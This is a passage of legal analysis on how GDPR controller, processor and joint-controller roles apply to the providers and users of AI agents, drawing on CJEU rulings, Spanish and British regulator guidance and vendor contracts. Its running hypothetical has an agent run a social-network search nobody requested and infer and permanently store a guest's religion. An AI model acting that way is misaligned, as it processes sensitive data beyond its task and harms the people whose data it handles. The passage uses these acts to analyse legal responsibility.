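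When joint controllers differ greatly in size, the arrangement between them tends to become another set of standard terms. After the ruling on fan pages, Facebook published an addendum in which it took primary responsibility for the data behind the visitor statistics. Page operators could accept it or give up their pages. The addendum gave visitors a party able to handle their requests, but the two controllers hardly decided together how to divide their duties.

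In *Russmedia* the Court also used Article 26 to argue against anonymity, because joint controllers cannot allocate their duties transparently if one of them does not know who the other is. This is demanding for any service whose users or partners change often, since it has to identify its joint controllers before it can agree anything with them.

Article 26(2) also requires the parties to make the "essence" of the arrangement available to data subjects. A pending case, C-287/26, raises the question of whether they must publish it. The wording permits either answer, because "make available" could mean publishing a summary or supplying one to those who ask. The European Data Protection Board's guidelines leave the method to the parties and accept both a privacy notice and an answer on request.

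The argument for publication is that people can only ask for an arrangement if they know it exists. A visitor to Fashion ID's website had no reason to suspect that a second company was involved. But small organisations would have another document to maintain, and Articles 13 and 14 already require each controller to identify itself and explain its processing. If the Court requires publication, and the controllers themselves know who the joint controllers are, an injured person will be able to identify them more easily.

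### If everyone is responsible

The best-known criticism of these rulings came from inside the Court, in the opinion on the Like button by Bobek (2018) in *Fashion ID GmbH & Co. KG v Verbraucherzentrale NRW e.V*. He asked where joint control would end if making the processing possible were enough, since internet providers and electricity companies do that too. He argued that making everyone responsible means that nobody is, so the party with real control can hide behind the others and the person the law is supposed to protect ends up worse off. Christopher Millard and his co-authors took up the concern in a 2019 editorial in *International Data Privacy Law*, warning in the title that at this rate everyone would become a joint controller.

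Bobek also proposed dividing the processing into operations and asking who helped determine the purposes and means of each, a remedy the Court largely adopted. A party is jointly responsible only for the stages it influences, and the extent of its responsibility within a stage depends on its degree of influence. The electricity company is not jointly responsible because it has no purpose of its own in the processing. Under this approach, the Court can keep a wide definition of the controller without making every party responsible for all of the processing.

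Limiting responsibility to particular stages of processing has worked fairly well. Under this limit, Fashion ID was not responsible for Facebook's later use of the data, and IAB Europe was not automatically responsible for the advertising that followed. The Court kept the limit in *Russmedia*. If Russmedia had passed the advertisement to partner websites, that would have been a separate operation for which it would in principle have been the only controller. If other sites copied the advertisement without permission, Russmedia was not the controller of their publications.

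But this was only limited help to Russmedia. Russmedia and the advertiser were both involved in the same stage, the original publication, so their responsibility could not be separated by stage. Although Russmedia was not responsible for the copies themselves, it had to take precautions against copying as part of its own duty of security. A later stage that a party does not control can therefore add to its duties at an earlier one.

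The principle that responsibility varies by degree had even less limiting effect. The Court repeated that joint controllers may bear different levels of responsibility, and it found that the advertiser had made the main decisions. But it then held that every controller, alone or joint, must fulfil all the obligations of the GDPR. It did not explain which duty becomes lighter for a party with a smaller share of responsibility. The general rule that measures must be appropriate to the risk moderates the burden, but that rule applies to a sole controller too.

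The degree of responsibility can still affect the size of a fine and how the parties divide compensation. Suppose the Romanian court orders Russmedia to pay the woman €7,000 and finds the advertiser 90% responsible. Russmedia could then claim €6,300 from the advertiser, but nobody has identified the advertiser. The identity checks the Court now requires would make such a claim more realistic in future cases.

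The woman is better off with two joint controllers than with one anonymous controller, because she can claim everything from the company she can find, so the outcome is not quite the one Bobek feared. That company bears the cost, whether or not it had the most control. This is defensible for a large platform that can change its own design, but harder to defend for the operator of a Facebook page, who cannot redesign Facebook and has no access to the data that visitors might ask about.

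In *Wirtschaftsakademie*, the only effective measure such a party could take was to take down its Facebook page. Germany's Federal Administrative Court decided in 2019 that the authority could act against the page's operator instead of Facebook, partly because this was the quicker way to end the infringement. A regional court upheld the order in 2021, ten years after the authority had issued it.

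## What roles do data protection authorities assign to those who build and run agents?

None of the Court's rulings on joint control described so far concerned an AI agent. Supervisory authorities have had to work out how the roles apply to agents, and those in Spain and Britain have published detailed views. Both say that an organisation remains responsible for what its agent does with personal data, however independently the agent acts.

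Data protection authorities disagree about the role of the company that supplies the technology. The AEPD treats a company that provides an agent as a service as a processor. The ICO, in its earlier work on generative AI, considered a company that offers a closed model more likely to be a joint controller with its customers. Many agent providers are in a similar position, because their customers can't see or change much of the product.

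### Spain: the agent as a means of processing

In its guidance of February 2026, the AEPD classifies an agent as a means of processing and part of an organisation's technical infrastructure. Using an agent is never a purpose in itself. An organisation can pursue a purpose such as arranging business travel with staff, ordinary software, an agent or a mixture of these, and the same agent can serve several purposes.

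The organisation is therefore the controller, since it has a purpose and chose the agent as a means to it. The AEPD applies this even to database searches that no employee requested. It traces them to the agent's design, its configuration and the users' prompts, and finds that the organisation took part in the design at least by choosing this agent. The organisation also decides how independently the agent acts, from only making proposals that a person carries out to acting while a person watches, so it can't use that independence as an excuse.

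This is close to the European Data Protection Board's view of standard cloud services, and it is just as hard on small firms that must accept the product as offered or go without it.

The controller must manage the new risks that the agent brings and also consider effects that are certain to occur, which the AEPD calls "critical impacts". For example, if an agent records everything a person writes, the recording affects that person's rights even if nothing ever leaks. The controller can try to make a leak less likely, but because the recording is certain to happen, the controller also has to ask whether the purpose justifies it at all.

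The AEPD determines the roles of outside companies by asking which organisations the controller would deal with if it did the same work without an agent, and what role each would have. If the agent only queries the same services as the employee it replaces, the controller needs no new legal basis. But the controller must account for any further processing that the agent's components cause, such as the model's host keeping copies of prompts in its logs.

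The guidance covers only organisations. The AEPD excludes domestic use of agents, although it notes that legal duties may arise there too, and does not examine how companies develop language models.

### Six situations

If an agent runs entirely on the organisation's own computers, there is no outside company to classify. But most agents call other services, and the AEPD distinguishes six situations.

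| What happens | Example | Role of the outside company |
|---|---|---|
| The agent fetches information that is not about a person | Opening hours, share prices | None, if the service cannot link the request to a user |
| The agent sends out information that is not about a person | Translation, storage, a language model's reasoning about a task | None, or processor if the service links the request to a user, for instance to remember the context |
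| The agent sends personal data to such a service | Translation of a letter that names someone | Processor |
| The agent fetches personal data | A search in a public register | Separate controller |
| The agent passes personal data to another organisation | A clinic's agent sends treatment costs to an insurer | Whatever it would be without an agent; the insurer is a separate controller |
| The agent itself is another company's service | An agent that handles data about a customer's staff or clients | Processor |

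A company's role can change from one request to the next. A translation service has no role when the agent sends it a museum's brochure without identifying the user, but it becomes a processor if the next text is a guest's email. The organisation may not know in advance which texts the agent will send, so treating the service as a processor from the start would be prudent.

In one of the AEPD's examples, an agent retrieves an employee's bill from a car rental agency that the organisation has hired. The English version introduces this case with "however", as a contrast to separate controllers, but then calls the agency a separate controller too. The AEPD later seems to cite the same example as a case of a processor, so the translation is probably wrong. Yet the Board treats a taxi firm with business customers as a controller, and a car rental agency is not very different. Comparing the agent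 with a human assistant gives a clear answer only if the law is already clear about the human assistant.

The comparison is also less helpful for the language model. Nobody in an office receives part of the correspondence from many unrelated activities and keeps a record of it, as the model's supplier does. The AEPD warns that this concentrates data, but it treats the problem as extra processing for the controller to manage and does not consider whether the supplier's role should change because of its central position.

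The controller must document the data flows and identify each company involved and its role. If the agent brings in new recipients, the controller must tell the people concerned who they are. The AEPD also warns of two changes that can happen after the contract is signed:

- A service may start using the data for purposes of its own, such as retraining a language model.
- A service may form a direct relationship with the user, for example by asking for consent on its own screen.

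Both may be lawful. For consent, however, users must know whom they are dealing with, and the agent must not give consent automatically without some control. An organisation that buys a complete agent must also check the chain of sub-processors. If the agent could seriously affect people, the AEPD expects evidence beyond the paperwork, such as tests of the service and a study of incidents that other controllers have reported. It also lists shifting all responsibility to the user or a human supervisor as a threat to data protection.

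### Britain: closed models and joint control

The ICO's *Generative AI fifth call for evidence* (August 2024) covered the whole generative AI supply chain. Its list of typical activities already included sending personal data to a travel booking website and interacting with other companies' agents.

The ICO asked who makes the "overarching decisions" about the processing, which include its purpose and the type, categories and sources of the data. A law firm that uses a language model to summarise documents clearly decides why and in what setting to use it. The firm may have much less influence over how the processing works, because the developer chose the training data and the model's architecture, put the safeguards in place and decided how to distribute the model.

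The roles depend on how open the model is. At the open end, a developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers it has learned in training. Another company can then change the model and run it on its own computers, and the ICO would probably treat that company as a separate controller. At the closed end, the developer keeps the weights, and customers send their data to its servers and have to accept decisions that they cannot change and often cannot examine. The ICO found joint control likely in this case because the developer's decisions can fix in advance, to some degree, how the customer's data will be processed.

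According to the ICO, a developer can also be a processor if the customer influences both the purposes and the means. In practice, this may require the developer to give the customer enough information to verify compliance. The developer may also have no role if it has only made a product that others use in their own processing.

In one of the ICO's scenarios, a developer trains a model, adapts it with a customer's data and runs the adapted version for that customer on its own cloud. The developer is the sole controller for the original training. It is a processor for adapting and running the model if the customer has meaningful influence over the overarching decisions. Without that influence, the two can be joint controllers because their purposes and means are "inextricably linked". If the developer later trains its general model on what people typed into the customer's version, it is a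 controller in its own right. If it had been a processor until then, it would first need the customer's agreement.

Another scenario is closer to how people instruct agents. A consultancy firm analyses the queries that members of the public type into a client's search application. The ICO considers that the firm could be a joint controller if the client gives only high-level instructions and the firm uses a lot of its own judgement. Instructions to an agent are usually high-level too, but the consultancy's staff exercise their judgement while they do the work, whereas an agent provider makes most of its choices when it designs the product.

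### The industry's objections

The ICO received 16 responses. Of the seven respondents who used its survey, five agreed with the analysis. Developers accepted that they are controllers when they develop a model, but most of the technology sector argued that developers become processors once a customer uses it, because the customer sets the purpose and the developer has too little control over what happens next.

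Several respondents also doubted that joint control would help anyone. One industry body feared that the stronger party would push its obligations onto the weaker one, and that access requests would take longer to answer. A technology company called joint control confusing and preferred clear contracts that define each party's role and liability.

The ICO kept its position. Given common practice with closed models, it thought developers were unlikely to be able to claim to be processors at the deployment stage. It replied that joint controllers do not have to share every duty equally and can set out who is responsible for what. This does not quite answer the point about bargaining power, because Facebook wrote the arrangement for its page operators by itself, and a large AI company could do the same.

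The ICO also rejected the argument that a developer using customers' data to improve its own models remains a processor because the customers benefit from the improvement. A company that processes data for its own purposes is a controller for that processing, even if others also benefit.

In its January 2026 report on agents, the ICO considers it essential to identify "one or more data controllers" so that the controls on agents are effective, and it confirms that the duties of controllers and processors still apply. It expects more of suppliers when their customers are members of the public, who are unlikely to have the skills to govern an agent or correct its mistakes. It says suppliers should practise good governance before they sell an agent and make sure that it suits its customers and their tasks. The ICO does not say whether this makes suppliers controllers.

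The report also has less authority than the Spanish guidance. In the *Next steps* chapter, the ICO describes the report as early thinking that readers should not take as guidance. Anyone who calls agent providers joint controllers under British law is therefore combining the 2024 position on closed models with what is now known about agents.

France's authority, the CNIL, decides the role of AI companies case by case. Under its 2024 guidance on developing AI systems, a company that assembles training data on its own behalf is a controller, while a company that builds a system on a customer's instructions can be a processor. The guidance also allows for joint controllers, so it is compatible with both the Spanish and the British answers.

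### Why the answers differ

| | AEPD | ICO |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Organisations that use agents | Companies that develop and use generative AI |
| Main test | The role a company would have if the same work were done without an agent | Real influence over the overarching decisions |
| Organisation that uses the system | Controller | Controller, alone or jointly |
| Company that supplies the system | Processor, if it provides the agent as a service | Joint controller more likely than processor, if the model is closed |
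| Supplier that uses customers' data for itself | May be lawful, but the customer must check | Controller for that use |
| Customer that lacks information about the supplier | Must assess the service and consider alternatives | Must ask for information or recognise that the supplier has control |

Both authorities apply the same definition of a controller but get different results, partly because they start from different points. The AEPD starts with an organisation that already has a purpose and asks how an agent fits in. From there, the supplier looks like any other contractor, such as a travel agency. The ICO starts with the development of a model and considers how the developer's decisions still affect the customer's use of it.

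The legal disagreement is whether a decision made before any customer's data arrive can determine the means of processing those data. A good argument against the ICO is that the choice of training data affects how well a model writes, but does not determine which guest's emails an agent reads, how long it keeps them or who receives them. These are the essential means that the Board reserves to the controller. If influence over quality were enough, the maker of a spelling checker that ran on its own servers could be a joint controller of every letter its customers wrote.

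This argument is weaker for an agent provider. The provider may decide which tools the agent can call, and therefore which companies can receive data, as well as what the agent stores in long-term memory and for how long. These choices are much closer to the essential means than the choice of training data is. The ICO developed its position for model developers, but its reasoning about influence fits many agent providers better.

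But influence alone does not make a supplier a joint controller. In the Court's rulings, each joint controller also had its own purpose. The ICO's reference to "shared objectives" leaves this point vague. Wanting to be paid can't be enough, because every payroll company wants that. A provider that uses customers' tasks to improve its product has its own purpose, but this use may be a separate operation for which it is a separate controller.

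The AEPD's answer is therefore the better starting point if the customer can limit the tools, set the retention period and refuse later changes. If the provider decides all of this and also pursues its own purposes in the same operation, "processor" describes its role poorly. The AEPD doesn't discuss such a provider in its guidance.

The AEPD and the ICO also draw different conclusions when a customer cannot establish what a service does with the data. The AEPD sees a reason to look for another service, while the ICO says it can be evidence that the supplier is in control. The AEPD's approach works well if better products are available, but the ICO's does more for people affected by a product that most organisations use anyway.

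### What changes for the injured person

The agent provider's role matters most to someone like the guest in the client visit, whose religion the agent inferred and stored. If the provider is a processor, the consultancy has to deal with the guest's request to delete this inference, and the provider has to help. If the provider and the consultancy are joint controllers, the guest can turn to either of them.

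The provider's duties also change. As a processor, it acts on the consultancy's instructions and relies on the consultancy's legal ground, but as a joint controller it needs its own legal ground and, for information about religion, an exception to the ban on processing special categories of data. It could hardly get explicit consent from a guest who has never heard of it, so it would have a strong reason to design the agent not to make or store inferences about religion. The consultancy may be unable to make that change itself.

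Compensation would also depend on the provider's role. Assume a court awards the guest €500 because the agent stored the inference unlawfully. If the provider is a processor that followed its instructions and met its own duties, the guest can claim only from the consultancy. The consultancy then bears the €500 unless its contract lets it recover money from the provider. If the provider and the consultancy are joint controllers and both are liable, the guest can claim the €500 from either, and a provider with 60% of the responsibility ends up paying €300.

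Joint control also has a drawback, because the provider may have to identify guests in its records, which it otherwise has no need to do, to answer their requests. The consultancy remains a controller under either approach, so the provider's duties do not relieve it of its own.

Contractual labels are not binding, so the parties cannot choose the role with the lighter obligations. The ICO observed that many companies describe themselves as controller and processor when joint control may be more accurate for some of their activities.

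### Guidance in preparation

British regulators are paying more attention to personal agents, which work for individual consumers. On 30 October 2026 the four members of the DRCF (the data protection, competition, financial and communications regulators) published a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026). The statement covers their work on personal agents and how existing law applies to them. Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, reads it as a reminder that the law already binds companies that offer agents to consumers.

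On 16 November the DRCF (2026) published a letter in which the same regulators told ministers what they expect of companies bringing personal agents to market. According to Loosemore, the regulators want companies to approach them early and openly, and complain that not all have done so. The AEPD's six situations are of limited use for these products because they assume that an organisation acts as controller, and a private person who uses an agent at home may not be a controller.

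In October 2026 the ICO opened a six-week call for evidence on agents, including on the question it left open in January. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, lists who counts as a controller among the call's six themes, along with security and logging. Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, reports that Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said at the same time that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". Neely (2026), in *AI agents*, reports that the ICO also acknowledged that current methods of training large models make it technically difficult to comply with data protection law, and that it has raised the matter with the government.

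The answers will feed into a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making. Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's new statutory duty to produce an AI code of practice* (2026) explains that this code will matter more than ordinary guidance because courts must take it into account in relevant cases and the ICO must have regard to it when enforcing the law. If the code states when an agent provider is a joint controller, a company that calls itself a processor will find it harder to defend that label in court.

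The code is one of several documents in preparation. The ICO (2026) consulted on draft guidance about automated decisions from 31 March to 29 May. The draft covers the special rules for such decisions, not all of data protection law. On the day the consultation closed, the ICO (2026) also announced dedicated guidance on agents for 2026/27. *AdTech 3.0* (ICO, 2026), a report on agents in online advertising published on 13 November, still described the ICO's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

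## Which role does each party hold at each step of one agent task?

The client visit contains at least nine operations that may involve a guest's details, and a party's role can differ from one operation to the next. We assume that the consultancy has a business subscription and that the agent provider buys access to the model from a separate developer. The employee works for the consultancy and so has no separate role.

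An answer is settled if it follows from the definitions or from official guidance on a comparable service, arguable if there are good reasons for more than one role, and missing if the rule depends on a decision or contract that nobody made.

| Operation | Likely roles | Rule that decides | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading mail and calendars | Consultancy: controller. Agent provider: processor | The consultancy has the purpose and the provider works for it | Settled for the consultancy; arguable for a provider that fixes how much the agent reads |
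| Sending text to the model | Consultancy: controller. Agent provider: processor. Model developer: sub-processor | The developer only runs the model, for a customer that is itself a processor | Settled, if the developer makes no other use of the text |
| Inferring religion | Consultancy: controller. Agent provider: processor or joint controller | A controller decides which data to process | Arguable for the provider |
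| Storing the inference in memory | Consultancy: controller. Agent provider: processor or joint controller | A controller decides how long to keep data | Settled if the consultancy controls the memory; otherwise arguable |
| Translating messages | Consultancy: controller. Translation service: processor or sub-processor | The service needs a contract and, as a sub-processor, prior authorisation | Settled for a service under contract; missing for one that the agent found |
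| Sending the guest list to the hotel platform's agent | Consultancy and platform: separate controllers | The platform uses the names to sell rooms, which is its own business | Settled for the booking, by analogy; arguable for anything else the agents exchange |
| Paying | Consultancy and bank: separate controllers | The bank decides which details it needs and how long to keep them | Settled |
| Searching the social network | Consultancy: probably controller. Social network: controller of its own records. Agent provider: unclear | A controller chooses the purpose | Missing, because nobody chose one |
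| Using the logs to improve the product | Agent provider or model developer: controller for that use | A company that processes data for its own purposes is a controller | Settled for training; arguable for repairs and safety |

### Reading the mail and running the model

The consultancy is the controller when the agent reads the consultancy's mailbox, because it wants to host its clients and connected the agent to its mail for such tasks. The agent provider reads the mail on the consultancy's behalf, so the AEPD would treat the provider as a processor.

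It is less clear who decides how much the agent reads. The agent needs a few dates, names and travel plans, but it may have access to every message. In the AEPD's example, an organisation needs to know whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. It could download the list, which would expose everyone on it, or ask the organiser about that one name. The outcome depends on how the organisation designs the task and what instructions it gives. But if the product offers access only to the whole mailbox or none of it, the provider has made part of that choice, and the choice of which data to process is an essential means.

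To plan each step, the agent sends text from the messages to the model developer. Under BRYTER's contract addendum, *Addendum Claude*, for example, Anthropic becomes an additional sub-processor when a customer activates its Claude models. Anthropic may process prompts and generate outputs, but it may not use them for training. The role is easy to assign because both the company and its function are known in advance.

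BRYTER's treatment of Microsoft is less convincing. BRYTER obtains the models through a Microsoft platform and states that Microsoft only provides the infrastructure and does not process the content. But transmitting personal data is also processing, so if readable text passes through Microsoft's servers, Microsoft would need a role too.

### Inferring and remembering

The consultancy needs to know that a guest wants kosher meals, but not the guest's religion. In an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Keivan Navaie describes a similar case in which a user asks an agent to arrange a doctor's appointment. The agent finds a discharge note that mentions diabetes and labels the mailbox "endocrinology" for later sorting. Navaie points out that the purpose has grown from scheduling a meeting to inferring health information, a special category of data.

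No person decided to process this kind of data in either case. The consultancy is still the controller, since the agent made the inference while working for it. The provider's role is harder to determine. It may have designed the agent to extract and save useful facts about people, without having religion in mind. Such a design gives it influence over an essential means, but to be a joint controller it would also need a purpose of its own.

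The consultancy is more clearly the controller for the agent's memory if it can switch off long-term memory, delete single entries and set a retention period, because the law reserves those decisions to a controller. The AEPD expects it to use these settings with care. In the AEPD's example, an agent handles customers' complaints and stores past cases to improve its later answers. The organisation has to ask whether the memory needs to contain the earlier customers' personal data at all, and whether it may use those data when dealing with someone else. Similarly, the consultancy could keep a note that this hotel can provide kosher meals without recording who asked for them.

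### Translators, hotels and banks

A translation service that the consultancy or the agent provider has hired is a processor or sub-processor. If the agent found the service during the task, there may be no contract. Without one, a service that only translates would still be a processor, but the arrangement would breach Article 28. If the service's standard terms let it keep the texts to improve its software, it would be a controller for that use, and the consultancy would have disclosed a guest's message without checking whether the disclosure was allowed. Navaie adds that a plug-in may act as a processor in one request and determine purposes and means in the next. He recommends that organisations keep a register that determines each service's role while the agent is running.

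The hotel platform sells rooms rather than data handling, so by analogy with the Board's taxi firm and the insurer in the AEPD's guidance, it is a separate controller for the booking. Using an agent does not change the platform's role. The company that supplies this agent would normally be the platform's processor, just as the provider of the employee's agent is the consultancy's processor.

The guest list may therefore pass through the platform, its agent provider, the developer of that agent's model and the hotel. The parties' roles are clear as long as the agents exchange only what a booking requires. If the platform's agent asks for dates of birth and the employee's agent supplies them, the consultancy has disclosed more data than it needed to, perhaps without anyone on either side having decided that it should.

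Payment is the easiest step to classify. The bank is a controller, as it is when it pays the consultancy's wages. A transfer that names only the consultancy and the hotel contains nothing about the guests. If the agent lists the guests in the payment reference, the bank is still a controller, but the consultancy has given the bank information it did not need.

### The search and the logs

Under the AEPD's reasoning, the consultancy is responsible even for the unrequested search on the social network, because it chose this agent. But neither the consultancy nor the provider chose a purpose for the search.

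The law firm Bristows asks whether the controller is the developer who designed the agent's functions or the party that set the task, and what would happen if another agent had set it. It sees joint control as a possible solution, but jokes that this way "we avoid having to actually answer the question". The criticism is fair, because naming two joint controllers would give the guest someone to complain to but would not establish which of them had decided on the search.

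Training a model on the logs is clearly the provider's own purpose. Using them for repairs is harder to classify, because fixing a fault that prevents this customer's bookings is part of the service, but studying everyone's bookings to design a new feature is not. The AEPD gives security and retraining as examples of purposes that may be unrelated to the customer's own.

The answers are firm only for known services with known functions, such as running the model, selling rooms or transferring money. They are weak where the agent chose the data, as with the inference about religion, or the recipient, as with a translation service it found on its own. They are weakest for the social-network search, where the agent chose the action as well.

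### What business customers sign

A contract could settle some of these points in advance. Under OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), which took effect in January 2026 for business customers, "OpenAI acts as a Data Processor on the Customer's behalf". Likewise, under Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), "Customer is the controller and Anthropic is Customer's processor."

Read literally, Anthropic's clause does not fit the client visit, because Anthropic's direct customer would be the agent provider, which is itself a processor. But the same addendum's international transfer clauses allow for a customer that is a processor, and OpenAI's addendum expressly describes OpenAI as a sub-processor when its customer is a processor. Anthropic's *How do I view and sign your Data Processing Addendum (DPA)?* explains that if the agent provider reaches Claude through another company's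 platform, that platform's terms apply instead.

These labels are plausible for the core service. OpenAI promises to process customers' data only to deliver its services, and Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* forbid Anthropic to train models on business customers' content. A company that runs a model on a customer's instructions, and has no purpose of its own for the data, looks much like the payroll company. The ICO might still disagree, since it considers joint control likely for closed models.

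The controller and processor labels are less certain where they depend on decisions that the customer cannot make. OpenAI's customers accept that they are "responsible for certain configurations and design decisions", including retention periods and deletion. This is reasonable if the product has a setting for each one. But if it has no setting for what the agent may infer about people, the provider has made that decision, and the clause cannot make it the customer's.

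OpenAI also counts what a customer enters through the service's tools as documented instructions. A 30-day retention period is a clear instruction, but "Organise the visit" barely specifies which data OpenAI should use or who may receive them, even if the contract treats it as an instruction.

Both companies' contracts fit the inference about religion poorly. Anthropic's addendum lists "None" under special categories of data. OpenAI's states that customers do not intend to transfer sensitive data "unless the user includes it unexpectedly in unstructured data". That exception may cover the guest's email, but not a conclusion the model draws from it. The mismatch does not make either company a controller, but a consultancy that regularly hosts guests with dietary or medical needs would have a contract that describes the data inaccurately.

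Anthropic's deletion terms raise a more serious difficulty. When a contract ends, Anthropic deletes the customer's data but may keep what is necessary to combat harmful use of its services. Under the GDPR, a processor may keep data after the service has ended only if EU or national law requires it. Anthropic would be keeping the data for its own purpose, preventing misuse, so it would probably be a controller for that data. OpenAI's addendum provides for longer storage only where the law requires it.

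OpenAI's general agreement with business customers also states that OpenAI and the customer are "not legal partners or agents but are independent contractors", as quoted in Loyal Agents' *Express disclaimer*. This does not affect their data protection roles, just as a payroll company is a processor even though it is an independent contractor.

### What consumers accept

The roles differ for personal accounts. Under OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), OpenAI's Irish company is the controller for users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, and its American company is the controller for users in Britain. Anthropic names its Irish company as the controller for users in all three places, according to the clause reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*.

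This label is well founded. OpenAI trains its models on consumers' content if they have left training enabled, and it uses past chats to personalise advertisements for users of its cheaper plans who consent. These are not the user's purposes. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026) explains that the company keeps a user's data for five years if the user allows it to train on the data.

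But the policies deal mainly with the user, and an agent also handles other people's data. OpenAI relies on its contract with the user as its legal ground for answering prompts. That ground applies only when the contract is with the data subject. A guest whose email the agent reads has no contract with OpenAI, so OpenAI would need a different ground for the guest's data. Anthropic has a separate privacy policy for non-users, in which it at least acknowledges that they have rights against it.

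Anthropic also limits its responsibility for outside services. In the policy that took effect in July 2026, it says that Claude may send a user's content to services the user connects, but that Anthropic "does not control, and is not responsible for, the data practices" of those services. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, includes the text in a comparison. Under the reasoning in *Fashion ID*, Anthropic can fairly disclaim responsibility for what a hotel platform does with a guest list after receiving it, but not for sending the list if Anthropic is a controller for that step.

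In the general version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), users accept responsibility for "all Actions" that the service takes for them, and acknowledge that these may not "operate as you intended". Anthropic has used a separate version for consumers in the European Economic Area. Loyal Agents, a project to make agents owe their users duties of loyalty, compared the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found that all four shift the risk of such actions to the user. These clauses may affect what the user and the company can claim from each other, but they do not bind the guest, who never agreed to them, or change who is a controller.

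A contract can also treat a private user as the controller. Under OpenAI's *ChatGPT Sites Data Processing Addendum* (2026), OpenAI is the processor for personal data collected by a website that an individual builds and publishes with ChatGPT. The individual's prompts count as documented instructions. The addendum excludes the conversations used to build the site, so OpenAI remains the controller for those. Assigning roles by operation is sound, but the arrangement assumes that a person who typed a few sentences into ChatGPT can perform a controller's duties towards the site's visitors.

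Suppose the employee had organised the client visit through a personal account instead of the consultancy's subscription. The agent could have read the same messages and booked the same rooms, but under the consumer terms its provider would be a controller and might train its models on the correspondence. The consultancy would probably still be a controller, since the employee was doing its work, but it would have no contract with the provider. The provider's additional purposes justify a different role for training and advertising. They do not justify counting the same design decisions about what the agent infers and remembers towards control in a personal account but not in a business one. That distinction would be justified only if the business customer had real power to change those decisions.

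## Who determines purposes and means when the agent is given only a goal?

The GDPR defines the controller as whoever decides why and how personal data is processed. In the client visit, the employee gave the agent a goal and a budget, and the agent decided most of the rest as it worked. Reed and colleagues argue that the consultancy's choice to use an agent was a human decision that covers everything the agent did.

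### Why choosing an agent may count as deciding

Their argument has three premises:

1. The controller is whoever decides the purposes and means of processing, and Article 5(2) makes it responsible for the outcome.
2. An organisation that puts to work an agent able to settle purposes and means by itself has made "a decision about the purposes and means of processing".
3. Nobody can separate what the agent later selects from the organisation's decision to use it.

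The organisation is therefore liable for the agent's choices and can't plead that the agent acted on its own. Reed and colleagues add that compliance with the GDPR, unlike compliance with the rules for online platforms, depends in theory on whether the controller achieved the required outcome, not on how careful it was.

Data protection authorities have already held organisations responsible for what their automated systems did. The Dutch tax authority used a system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. According to Reed and colleagues, the tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate and that the problem was a poorly understood model. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this, saying that an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its output is responsible for it. Authorities in France, Britain, Italy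 and Greece likewise held Clearview AI responsible for software that had gathered more than three billion images of faces.

These cases support the argument only in part. Clearview AI was in the business of collecting images of faces, and the tax authority had chosen to look for fraud, so their software served purposes they already had. Neither case involved software starting something its owner had no purpose for, as the agent did when it searched the social network.

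The second premise is also too broad. The AEPD treats an agent as a means of processing and never as a purpose. If that is right, the consultancy decides something about how it will use personal data when it chooses an agent, but nothing about why. The reason comes from its wish to host its clients.

### Goals and purposes

Reed and colleagues distinguish two kinds of autonomy, following a 2025 paper by Erik Miehling and co-authors. Goal autonomy is the freedom to choose what to achieve, and only the human user has it. Solution autonomy is the freedom to choose how to achieve it, and the user grants this to the agent. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Minding Mindful Machines* finds that industry definitions also emphasize that agents have more autonomy over how they reach a goal.

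This seems to match the GDPR's division, with the goal as the purpose and the solution as the means. On that reading, if only the user can set goals, an agent can never determine a purpose. The argument about deployment rests on the assumption that it can, so the two statements are compatible only if a goal is different from a purpose.

A goal is the result the user wants, while a purpose in the GDPR is the reason for using particular data. Suppose an employee asks an agent to plan an evening programme, and the agent looks up one guest on a social network to find out what that person enjoys. Finding out a guest's interests is a purpose in data protection law, and one the guest may not expect, even though the employee sees it as just part of the solution. An agent that is free to choose how to reach a goal can therefore also choose purposes, on a smaller scale, whenever a subtask needs new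 data.

An employer gives its staff similar freedom but can usually predict which subtasks they would consider unacceptable. Reed and colleagues think agents are less predictable because they may confuse correlation with causation or tolerate risks that their users would not.

### Responsible, but not necessarily compliant

Under this argument, the guest has someone to hold responsible, but that does not establish that the consultancy was allowed to process the data. Article 5 requires a controller to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes", so the controller has to know the purpose before collecting anything. It must then limit the data to what that purpose requires.

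The argument makes the consultancy's position worse. If choosing an agent means deciding on every purpose the agent may later select, then the consultancy's purpose on the day it subscribed was whatever the agent would go on to do, which is not a specified purpose. Giving an agent more freedom therefore makes it easier to hold the organisation responsible and harder for the organisation to show that it complied with the law.

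Reed and colleagues expect regulators to soften this in practice. Regulators tend to be more lenient with organisations that followed their guidance, and heavy penalties for isolated failures are hard to justify because no governance system can prevent every failure. They think this reduces the standard to "due diligence", which is stricter than reasonable care but less strict than an absolute obligation. That is plausible for fines, but it matters less to the guest, because a regulator's enforcement policy does not bind a court deciding compensation.

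They also think an organisation must use technical restrictions to keep its agent within the processing it expects, and that policies for reviewing what the agent decided are not enough. The consultancy could give the agent access only to its correspondence with this client, switch off long-term memory and block social networks. Such limits would also remove much of the weakness in the argument, because an organisation that chooses a restricted agent determines far more about data and purposes than one that chooses an unrestricted agent.

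### Who decided to record a guest's religion?

In the client visit, both companies made general choices about the essential means, which the law reserves for the controller. Suppose the agent's memory keeps entries until someone deletes them.

| Essential means | What the consultancy decided | What the agent provider decided | What the agent settled during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which data | To connect its mail and calendars | To let the agent save useful facts | To turn a request for kosher meals into a record of religion |
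| About whom | To invite eight guests | Nothing | To make this record about one of them |
| For how long | Nothing | To keep entries until someone deletes them | To use long-term memory instead of the notes for this task |
| Who has access | Which employees may use the agent | To make saved facts available in later tasks | Nothing more |

Nobody at either company decided to record a guest's religion. The model associates kosher food with Judaism because its training data did.

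The consultancy can still be the controller. In the case about door-to-door preaching, the religious community was a controller even though it knew only in general terms that its members took notes. An organisation that uses an agent would struggle to claim that it knows less, because the ICO has publicly warned that agents may infer special category data even when their purpose doesn't involve such data.

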